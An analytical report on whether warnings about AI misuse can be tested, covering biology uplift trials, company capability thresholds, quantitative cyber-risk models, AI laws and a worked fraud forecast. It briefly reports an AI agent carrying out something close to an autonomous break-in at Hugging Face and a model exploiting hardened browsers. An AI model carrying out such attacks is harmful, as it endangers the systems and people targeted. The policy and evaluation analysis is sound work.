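Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, described its lessons in a post for METR (2026), where he works. He thought the result implied a lower risk from AI in biology than most experts had inferred from tests like the virology one. The trial also settled an old dispute about how well novices do by themselves, which gives later trials a baseline.

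Righetti then cautioned that a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it, and that many people are slow to learn. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, which is evidence against the simplest form of this objection, that participants used AI too little.

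The sceptics had usually argued that novices using a chatbot would still lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and can't easily put into words. Before the trial's results appeared, Epoch AI had concluded that companies' biological tests didn't answer this objection, and that researchers would probably need studies with people in real laboratories. The first large study of this kind supported the sceptics, at least for the models of mid-2025.

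Later work attributed part of the failure to the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. The analysis found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 gave correct advice where the older ones had failed. Hong and colleagues had also noticed wrong advice in one of the core tasks. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

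If bad advice was the main obstacle, novices using 2026 models should do much better than 7%, but if the obstacle was practical skill, better advice should change little. Until somebody runs a trial with those models, the improvement in advice is the same sort of evidence as the virology test, which led most forecasters to expect too much.

Anthropic, which co-sponsored the trial, could have committed itself beforehand to how the results would change its assessment of risk, but it only partly did. Two weeks after the last session, it wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that the results would be "important to informing our assessment of risk", but it didn't say which results would raise that assessment and which would lower it.

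The same post shows why that matters. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and simple tasks, and found no uplift because everybody did well with or without AI. Anthropic called the pilot weak evidence about uplift, but thought it suggested that tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than people believed. The larger trial also found no clear uplift on the main measure, this time because nearly everybody failed. Neither result would reassure a worried reader, since universal success would mean that the work is easy and universal failure might only mean that the models need another year. Each inference is reasonable on its own, but the trial can't reassure somebody who makes both after the fact.

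### Uplift on paper and in the laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* appeared in February 2026, the same month as Hong and colleagues' paper, and seems to contradict it. The study gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. On one of the eight sets, which asked for long answers about virology, the AI group scored slightly lower than the others (0.534 against 0.582), a difference small enough to be chance.

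The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is probably right, though the studies also differed in their participants and models. Anyone who had predicted in 2025 that AI would give novices "significant uplift in biology" could have cited the first study as proof, and a critic could have cited the second as evidence against it.

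Amodei's "doubling or tripling" has a similar problem. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both from Anthropic's trials. In those trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. If he meant these ratios, they measure how much AI improved the written plans. A plan with 2.5 times the score doesn't necessarily have 2.5 times the chance of working, and the chance could still be close to zero.

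In November 2026 the AI company Reflection used a different comparison. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices planned better with its new model, Beam, than with Kimi K3, an existing model from Moonshot, and reports that the results were not statistically significant. This design suits a company deciding whether a release would add to the danger, but it would show no difference between two models that both help a great deal. "No significant uplift" therefore means something different in Reflection's report than in Active Site's. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

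None of these studies covers trained biologists in a laboratory. Righetti considers such studies essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and researchers have to define success at work nobody has done before. The known cases of worrying use also involve trained people. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that scientists had used Claude for risky biological research in five cases, which Anthropic blocked. These cases are evidence about who seeks help from AI, but they can't confirm a forecast about novices.

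### Why quiet years prove so little

Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% and another puts it at 0.3%. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.985¹⁰, or 86%, if the risk is 1.5%, and 0.997¹⁰, or 97%, if it is 0.3%. Ten years without one therefore multiply the odds of the higher estimate against the lower by about 0.89, the ratio of those probabilities. An observer who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now give the higher one a 47% chance of being right.

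Each quiet year multiplies the odds on the higher figure by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988. An observer would need about 250 consecutive quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1 against it, and by then the AI systems and defenses of 2028 would no longer exist. The institute's forecasts covered only 2028, and a quiet 2028 would lower the observer's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 49.7%. Brier scores don't help either, since a quiet year gives scores of 0.000225 and 0.000009, and almost any forecaster who gives a small number does very well.

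An epidemic is five times as likely under the 1.5% estimate as under the lower one, so seeing one would raise the undecided observer's confidence in the higher estimate to 83% and outweigh more than 130 quiet years. But the observer would have to know that humans had caused it, and people still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. Even proof of a release would not show whether AI had contributed.

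Safeguards are just as hard to judge this way. The experts in the 2025 study thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk would be 1.25%. They put it at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against manipulation and the law made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress for screening of synthetic materials. If Congress agrees and no epidemic follows, the signers may want to say that the screening worked. On the experts' figures, they would need about 350 years without an epidemic to show this at odds of 20 to 1.

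Forecasting smaller events of the same kind, such as arrests of people trying to make a pathogen, could shorten the wait. If these were ten times as common on both views, the risks to compare would be 15% and 3% a year, and about 23 years without such an event would give odds of 20 to 1 for the lower estimate. That is still too slow for a decision about next year's model, and it assumes that small and large events become more common together.

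### Indicators that move first

The harm is too rare to score forecasts against, so forecasters need a leading indicator, something measurable that should change before the harm does. The Active Site trial is a good one in several respects. It takes weeks, has a control group, and measures something an attacker would need. Righetti wants such trials about twice a year. Active Site's cost $1.9 million, which he considers affordable, and he thinks people who can run them well are scarcer than money.

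An indicator is useful only if people say in advance what they would conclude from it. The institute asked forecasters to do this for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished the core tasks. In that case, their median forecast of the probability of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

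These answers show that the forecasters saw only a loose link between the trial and the harm. A fivefold advantage from AI would only about double their estimate of the risk. Novices in the trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and an attacker would also need a motive and a way to avoid notice.

A conditional forecast also doesn't claim that the condition causes the change in risk. A forecaster who learns that AI helps novices five times as much in 2026 learns that AI has progressed quickly, and may raise their estimate of the risk partly because skilled people will have better tools too. Blocking novices' access would then remove only part of the added risk. The institute's questions about safeguards are better for estimating the effect of a precaution, because they vary the precaution and hold AI's ability fixed.

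Suppose a forecaster writes, "There is a 15% chance that a repeat of the trial by the end of 2027 will find at least 20% of the AI group and no more than 8% of the internet group finishing the core tasks. If it does, I put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2029 at 0.7%, and otherwise at 0.2%." If somebody runs the trial, anyone can check the first sentence against the published results. Nobody will ever find out whether 0.7% was the right number, but together the two sentences imply an overall risk of 0.15 × 0.7% + 0.85 × 0.2%, or about 0.28%, which anyone can compare with what the forecaster says elsewhere.

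That number is still a judgement, even when forecasters agree. After 65 of the 77 had seen the trial's results and the group's earlier answers, their estimates of the risk fell within a much narrower range, which Parry and colleagues describe as greater consensus. But people who read the same evidence and each other's estimates tend to converge whether or not the estimates are right.

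## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and laws

AI companies seldom publish a probability for an epidemic or a major cyberattack. Instead they publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

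A capability threshold depends on a prediction that a model with a certain ability will increase some serious harm if nobody adds safeguards. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model has the ability, but it is much harder to find out whether the ability leads to the harm, because companies add safeguards to models above the threshold and nobody sees what would have happened without them. A threshold that is too high is easier to detect than one that is too low, because companies release models below it with fewer precautions, and a disaster involving one of them would expose the mistake.

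### The current thresholds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, restates its thresholds as numbered tiers. In biology and chemistry, the tier that matches High covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In hacking, the tier that matches High covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", such as by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The hacking tier that matches Critical covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or that can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a general goal.

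*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines its thresholds by harm instead of ability. A model crosses the hacking threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The biology threshold is similar and covers help to people with low to medium resources.

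The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the upper one, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version that the right threshold for hacking was "not clear at present", and it dropped hacking from the policy in February 2026.

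Each of these lines suggests some evidence that would show a company had misplaced a model.

| Threshold | Evidence that a model is wrongly above the line | Evidence that a model is wrongly below it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, help to novices in biology | Novices with the unprotected model do no better in a laboratory than novices with 2021 tools | They do much better |
| OpenAI, Critical hacking | The model breaks into few of an agreed list of hardened systems | It breaks into many of them |
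| Anthropic, novel weapons | A funded team with the model does no better than one with 2023 models | It does as well as a team with a leading specialist |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Losses are no higher than they would be without generative AI | Attackers using the model cause severe extra losses |

Only the evidence on novices is fairly easy to collect, but OpenAI has not said how much help counts as "meaningful". Nobody can safely run the full test for novel weapons, because it would mean designing one, so testers use harmless substitutes. Google DeepMind's comparison requires estimating a world that nobody can observe.

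The Hugging Face break-in shows how a rating can depend on a threshold's wording, because OpenAI's agents did something close to carrying out a novel attack from a general goal. OpenAI says the attack did not involve Astra, which later became the first model it rated Critical, and it had rated its earlier models no higher than High. If a model rated High carried out the attack, either OpenAI had rated it too low, Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, or the strategy was not "novel". OpenAI has not defined those words precisely enough for an outsider to tell which.

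Anthropic changed its upper threshold after its models had arguably met the old wording. The version in force in April 2026 covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. That month, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" gave significant help on a literal reading of those words, but said that this reading missed the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text.

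Anthropic came close to claiming that a failed prediction meant something else when it reworded its higher threshold, but it announced the problem itself, and the new wording is easier to check. The footnotes define a well-funded team as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, the rare experts as a group of perhaps hundreds, and the baseline as the best AI of 2023. However, Anthropic kept the wording of the lower threshold after saying it was hard to be confident whether a model passes it. It also says it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

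Events after a release can sometimes test a threshold, because freely downloadable models eventually catch up and their users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High for hacking in February 2026. If downloadable models are six to eight months behind, as CyberScoop estimated, attackers would have had a comparable model between August and October. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September. The attacks gained speed and scale without using new techniques, which is roughly what we should expect if AI removed "bottlenecks to scaling". The rise doesn't show that the ability leads to severe harm, and attacks might have risen with weaker models too.

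### "Cannot rule out"

Companies often treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold without concluding that it has. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that August, saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold for biology. OpenAI now describes this as a general practice when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

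Adding filters when a company cannot rule out a dangerous ability is sensible, because tests can miss an ability and extra filters do far less harm than an epidemic would. But "we cannot rule it out" describes what the company knows, so no later event can contradict it. Misuse would seem to confirm it, and a year without misuse would not count against it.

In April 2026, two months after the Active Site trial reported no clear benefit to novices, OpenAI and Anthropic still applied their precautionary ratings to new models. This was reasonable, because the trial was small and the new models were more capable. But neither company had said what trial result would lead it to lower a rating.

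Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, experts with Opus 4 wrote plans that scored 1.82 times as high as those of experts without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. A later model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the ratios came without error ranges, so chance could explain all of these differences. Another Anthropic trial had given Opus 4 a ratio of 2.53, above the limit, so a limit of 2 is a usable criterion only if the company also names the trial, the participants and the scoring method.

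In one case OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite answer. It announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had taken over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a single file, and had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On a set of 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, it did much better than OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities.

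This is strong evidence of skill, but it is hard to compare with the definition. The post describes expert assessments of one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI's plain-language summary is also looser than the definition, replacing "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". If critics argued that Astra fell short of Critical and OpenAI disagreed, the text would not settle the matter.

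Still, a company could make a precautionary rating checkable by forecasting whether later tests will confirm it. The announcements were three and a half weeks apart, so if OpenAI had given an 80% chance on August 7 that its tests would confirm the rating within a month, the forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.04. After several such forecasts, readers would know whether "cannot rule out" usually means 20% or 80%. It would be better for an outside evaluator to resolve the forecasts, since the company would otherwise be judging its own tests.

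In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, which may change these definitions. If it does, it will matter whether OpenAI also publishes how models it has already rated would be rated under the new text.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, want to replace words such as "significantly" with estimates of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that a number is easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the yearly figures barely move, something clearly needs revising.

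A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For ransomware attacks by a criminal group on small and medium-sized businesses, it works as follows:

1. The researchers define the scenario by its attacker, target and method.
2. They split the yearly harm into four factors, which are the number of groups, the attacks each group attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each stage, such as getting into the network and spreading through it.
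3. They estimate a baseline for attackers without useful AI, mostly from crime data and case studies that predate its wide use by criminals.
4. They choose benchmarks to represent AI ability. One, Cybench, has 40 hacking puzzles, and the other, BountyBench, has 40 real software flaws.
5. They ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular benchmark task. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess and a range for 50 combinations of factor and task, discussed the answers with the others, and then answered again.
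6. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a range of possible yearly losses. The average of these losses is the expected harm.

Suppose 100 groups each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 110, the attempts per group to 60 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes 110 × 60 × 0.03 × $200,000, or about $40 million. Together, these modest changes double the harm, which a threshold based on one ability at a time could miss.

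SaferAI estimated that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of its nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. These estimates are very uncertain. For the small-business scenario, the researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these errors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the model's.

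The human experts worked on only that scenario, so the results for the other eight rely on the language model. The two falls may also be partly an artifact, because Murray and colleagues found that the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average.

The exact numbers come with a warning not to use them for decisions or treat them as forecasts. The warning is honest, but it weakens the case for using numbers, because if a tenfold increase isn't a forecast, a year in which losses don't rise is no evidence against it.

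### A common threshold

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues at Brown University and a French AI safety center used the same kind of calculation to propose minimum thresholds for all companies. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model: 1 for public access through its servers, less for restricted access, and potentially more for a downloadable model, because users can strip out its safeguards.

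One analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On its assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. The added cost is proportional to the starting estimate, so the uncertainty in that estimate alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. To keep the added cost under $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

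An increase of $68 billion on $500 billion is about 14%, which would be hard to see in any statistics. The losses that Americans report to the FBI grew by about a third between 2023 and 2024. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defenders' AI cancelled all the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, the increase would fall to about $18 billion.

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that doesn't depend on these dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards if its model completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, given a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. The lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate would have to be above zero, so that one lucky success wouldn't be enough.

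This is much easier to check than "meaningful assistance", but the safeguard against luck doesn't work. The chosen method puts the lower end above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the line in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty. Requiring a lower end above 2%, for example, would solve this. Two successes in ten attempts would then be enough, but one would not.

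Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible common threshold for biology. They divide an attack into six stages and say AI has helped most with those that depend on information. Its effect on obtaining materials, preparing an agent and releasing it matters more, but researchers have little data on that effect. There have also been too few attacks to check any of the estimates against.

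The main criticism of all these figures is that they are guesses expressed as numbers, and the researchers who produced them concede much of this. Anterola and colleagues chose many of their inputs themselves, and adjusted the baseline for each type of attack so that the total came to $500 billion. Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, and that nuclear power and aviation made a similar shift from verbal descriptions to numbers.

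The reply is partly convincing. If an expert puts the chance of spreading through a network at 60%, testers can check that estimate on a simulated network, whereas "significant" is too vague to be proven wrong. The comparison with aviation is weaker, because aviation regulators can check failure rates against millions of flights, and engines don't change their behavior to get around a new precaution, as criminals do. The models' estimates for individual steps are therefore more useful as predictions than their totals.

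### What the laws count as a catastrophe

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks provided a foundation for the main laws on advanced AI. The laws specify an amount of harm, which most of the frameworks did not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature set the figure at 100 people when it passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but the amended law follows California's definition.

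These numbers still leave room for dispute. If one criminal group used AI to extort $600,000 from each of 2,000 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but it is unclear whether that would count as one incident or 2,000. A forecaster who uses the definition also has to decide what "materially contribute" means when the criminals could have committed the crime without AI.

SB 53 also limits how the harm can come about. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people still made the main decisions, so a similar attack might not qualify however much damage it did. For weapons, the model must have given expert-level help.

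OpenAI and Anthropic each use one definition of catastrophic harm to comply with the law and another in their own policies. OpenAI's compliance framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and omits the serious injuries that SB 53 includes. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in what it calls its plain meaning, such as threats to human existence, and covers the legal definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would fall well short of the harm described in either company's own policy.

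The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, focuses on method rather than a casualty figure. Signatories write scenarios for each major risk, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm in words or numbers, and set measurable tiers. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. These dated forecasts would be easy to score if published, but the code requires companies to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is needed to deal with the risk.

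### Incident reports as evidence

Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports these laws require will improve their estimates. The reports could also be used to resolve predictions, but outsiders will see little of them.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A yearly summary from 2027, without names |
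| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly report from a new office, after the law takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No regular publication |

California exempts the individual reports from its public records law. A forecaster could use the yearly summary to check a prediction such as "companies will report at least three critical safety incidents in 2027", but not a prediction about a particular company's model. The summary will combine incidents from different companies, and a reader won't be able to tell which model was involved or whether its developer had rated it above a threshold.

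The summary will probably include no misuse cases in most years, whether or not the thresholds are in the right place. Under SB 53, companies have to report harm from misuse only when a catastrophic risk has materialized, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The other reportable incidents mostly concern stolen models and models that escape control. Companies don't have to report smaller cases that could test a threshold sooner, such as a novice they catch asking for help with a pathogen. The public learns about those mainly from voluntary company reports, and the companies choose which cases to include.

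## What the claims lacked, and how to write them so that they can fail

The public will see little of the incident reports that the new laws require, so people who warn about AI misuse will have to make their warnings checkable themselves. A checkable prediction needs an actor, an act, a role for AI, a baseline, a size, a date, a probability and a source. Of the six cases, only the forecasts of the Active Site biology trial came close to having all eight.

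| Case | What the claim specified | What it left out | How people read it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The acts, loosely, and the model's part in them | Size, baseline, date, probability, source | Critics saw a false alarm and supporters a sensible trial; OpenAI recast its reasons in 2025 |
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | A natural date, and sometimes a list of countries | What "disrupt" meant, size, probability, source | The damage was to trust, or it arrived in 2026 |
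| NCSC assessments, 2024–26 | A probability and a period for nearly every judgement | Size, baseline, source | The NCSC described its first forecast as fulfilled within a year |
| Claude Mythos and the Five Eyes alert, 2026 | AI's part, with test results behind it | Size, probability, an end to "months" | Each side quoted the test scores that suited it, and a rise in attacks fit most readings |
| Forecasts of the biology trial, 2025 | Two groups, a task, a success rate and a trial to settle it | How the result should change decisions about safeguards | The models were too old, or people used them badly |
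| Capability thresholds | The actor and the ability | Date, probability, the meaning of "meaningful" and "significantly" | Anthropic reworded a threshold that its models had arguably crossed |

How a claim could be reinterpreted depended largely on which detail it lacked. When officials didn't define disruption, others could shift its meaning from effects on election results to effects on trust. The NCSC gave no baseline, so any rise in attacks could count as confirming its claim. When a claim did include the relevant detail, readers could see the reinterpretation. The World Economic Forum gave a two-year window, so anyone who counts the 2026 midterms in its favor has to extend that window openly.

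The cases also show that one strong part isn't enough to make a claim testable. The NCSC attached careful probabilities to vague events, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe dangerous abilities at length but give no probabilities for them.

Some of the gaps are excusable because only the NCSC and the trial's forecasters set out to predict. OpenAI was justifying a decision in 2019, the home secretary wanted voters to be alert, and a capability threshold is a promise about what a company will do. But the others could have written down the predictions they relied on and still given their warnings.

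### A template for companies and evaluators

Forecasting platforms have to word questions carefully because their users complain when one resolves unfairly. Metaculus publishes its rules in *Question writing and submission guidelines* and gives a checklist to the volunteers who approve questions. Most of the reasons in the table below come from those two documents. The reason for describing AI's part comes from *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions that lists "trivial pathways" among the common failures. The reason for naming contrary outcomes comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), for which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger said in advance what would change their minds.

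| Part | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One plain sentence | Readers remember the headline, so it should be no stronger or weaker than the criteria |
| Actor | Who does the harm, and to whom | Disputes usually start with an undefined term |
| AI's part | What the AI system contributes | Otherwise the claim can come true in a trivial way |
| Baseline | Recent figures, and where they are heading anyway | A threshold that the trend will cross by itself tests nothing |
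| Threshold | The size the harm must reach, with units | "Serious" leaves the decision to the resolver's taste |
| Date | First and last day, and when the resolver decides | Phrases like "in the coming years" lose their meaning as time passes |
| Source | A named publication, and a second in case it stops | Datasets disappear |
| Probability | A number | Words such as "likely" can't be scored |
| Outcomes against | Results that would make the author less worried | Both sides can then see what is at stake |
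| Safeguards | One probability with the precaution and one without | A forecast can prompt people to prevent the event |
| Ambiguous cases | Rules for double counting, missing data and renamed categories | Authors can foresee many edge cases |
| Outside resolver | A person or body other than the author | Authors have a stake in the answer |
| Log of changes | Each change with its date, and the old wording | Edits can alter what earlier forecasts meant |

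The outside resolver is probably the hardest part to arrange. Metaculus lets only its own administrators settle questions, and it rejects most questions that would take them more than about fifteen minutes. Questions about misuse often take longer, so a company would have to pay somebody to settle them. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council", a group that would judge questions with no clear source for the answer. A council could decide whether an attack was "advanced", provided its members don't work for the forecaster.

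Metaculus also advises against questions that depend on whether somebody uses a particular phrase. One of its bad examples is whether any US government body will "conclude" that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Officials under pressure choose vaguer words, and people then argue about whether those words count. A forecast that a government will "attribute" an attack to AI has the same weakness. Formal terms are an exception, so the NCSC's grade of "nationally significant" is usable, even though outsiders can't see how its staff apply it.

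### A fraud crisis, drafted four times

In July 2025 Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that there was a "significant impending fraud crisis". According to Fortune (2025), he worried that AI tools could imitate a customer's voice, pass a bank's security check and move money. The words "impending" and "crisis" specify neither a deadline nor a size, so rewriting the warning to make it testable is a good exercise.

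A first draft might ask, "Will AI cause a fraud crisis in the United States by 2027?" This question fails because, on one reading, the answer was yes before anybody could make a forecast. Nine days after Altman spoke, the security executive Haywood Talcove (2025) argued in *I'm a cybersecurity CEO who advises over 9,000 agencies* that the crisis was "already here".

A second draft could include a number and ask, "Will people report more than $25 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) for 2027?" IC3 collects complaints about online crime, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses at $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. At that growth rate, the total will pass $25 billion in 2026, a year earlier than the question asks about. Losses had also grown from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, so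 this question would mostly test whether an old trend continues.

A real forecast has the same problem. Lalchand, Srinivas and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, predicted that generative AI "could enable" American fraud losses of $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. They gave the growth rate as 32% a year, though reaching $40 billion takes 34%. They chose growth rates for the 26 types of fraud that IC3 tracks, under three scenarios for how widely criminals adopt AI. At 32% a year, losses would have been about $21.4 billion in 2025, very close to IC3's figure. But the losses IC3 recorded had already grown by an average of 44% a year from 2020 to 2023, so the match is weak evidence of AI's effect.

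A third draft might ask only about AI: "Will losses in AI-related complaints exceed $3 billion in 2027?" IC3 began labelling such complaints in 2025 and counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The label means only that the report mentions AI. It therefore covers somebody who puts his savings into a fake AI company, even if the fraudster never used AI, but misses somebody who wires money to a cloned voice without suspecting it. The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment fraud don't realize how far AI may be involved. More news coverage of voice cloning would raise the figure even if criminals changed nothing, and with one year of data there is no trend to compare it with.

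The fourth draft combines two measures with different faults. Four of IC3's crime types depend on pretending to be someone else: business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier), tech support fraud, government impersonation, and romance scams (including fake family emergencies).

| Losses reported to IC3 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
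| The four impersonation crimes | $4.9 billion | $5.3 billion | $6.9 billion |
| All complaints that mention AI | Not recorded | Not recorded | $0.9 billion |

The impersonation losses grew by 8% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. If they keep growing at the average of those two rates, they will reach about $9.7 billion in 2027, or $11.7 billion at the 2025 rate. A threshold of $14 billion, about double the 2025 figure, is above both. To make the question about AI, it can also require that complaints mentioning AI account for at least 5% of these losses, compared with 1.1% ($76 million) in 2025. A crime wave without AI would probably not meet the 5% condition, and extra publicity about AI would not by itself push losses past $14 billion. If both happened together, the question would wrongly resolve yes.

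The criteria have to name the table they rely on, because tables in the same FBI report can disagree. The 2025 report gives two figures for what people over 60 lost to tech support fraud, and they differ by $149,200. Its two figures for the same group's losses to threats of violence differ by the same amount in the other direction, so the FBI probably filed one complaint under different crimes in different tables. The FBI also changes its categories. It added charity fraud in 2025 and turned crimes against children from a crime type into a label.

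With these repairs, a warner writing in December 2026 could publish the following. The probabilities are invented.

| Part | The fraud forecast |
|---|---|
| Claim | Reported losses to impersonation fraud will double between 2025 and 2027, and victims will link far more of them to AI |
| Actor | Anyone who commits one of the four impersonation crimes, as IC3 defines them |
| AI's part | Complaints mentioning AI make up at least 5% of the losses, against 1.1% in 2025 |
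| Baseline | $6.9 billion in 2025, heading for $9.7 billion to $11.7 billion in 2027 |
| Threshold | At least $14 billion, not adjusted for inflation |
| Date | IC3's figures for January 1 to December 31, 2027; the resolver decides by July 31, 2028 |
| Source | The report's three-year table of losses and its table of losses that mention AI; if the FBI stops publishing them, its written answer to the resolver |
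| Probability | 70% |
| Outcomes against | If the 2026 total is under $8.2 billion, the forecast drops to 20% |
| Safeguards | 70% if banks' rules stay as they are, 45% if regulators make banks hold large first-time transfers for a day from July 2027 |
| Ambiguous cases | Complaints from abroad count; renamed categories count under their new names; if nobody can get the AI figure, the forecast is void |
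| Outside resolver | A forecasting platform with no tie to the author |
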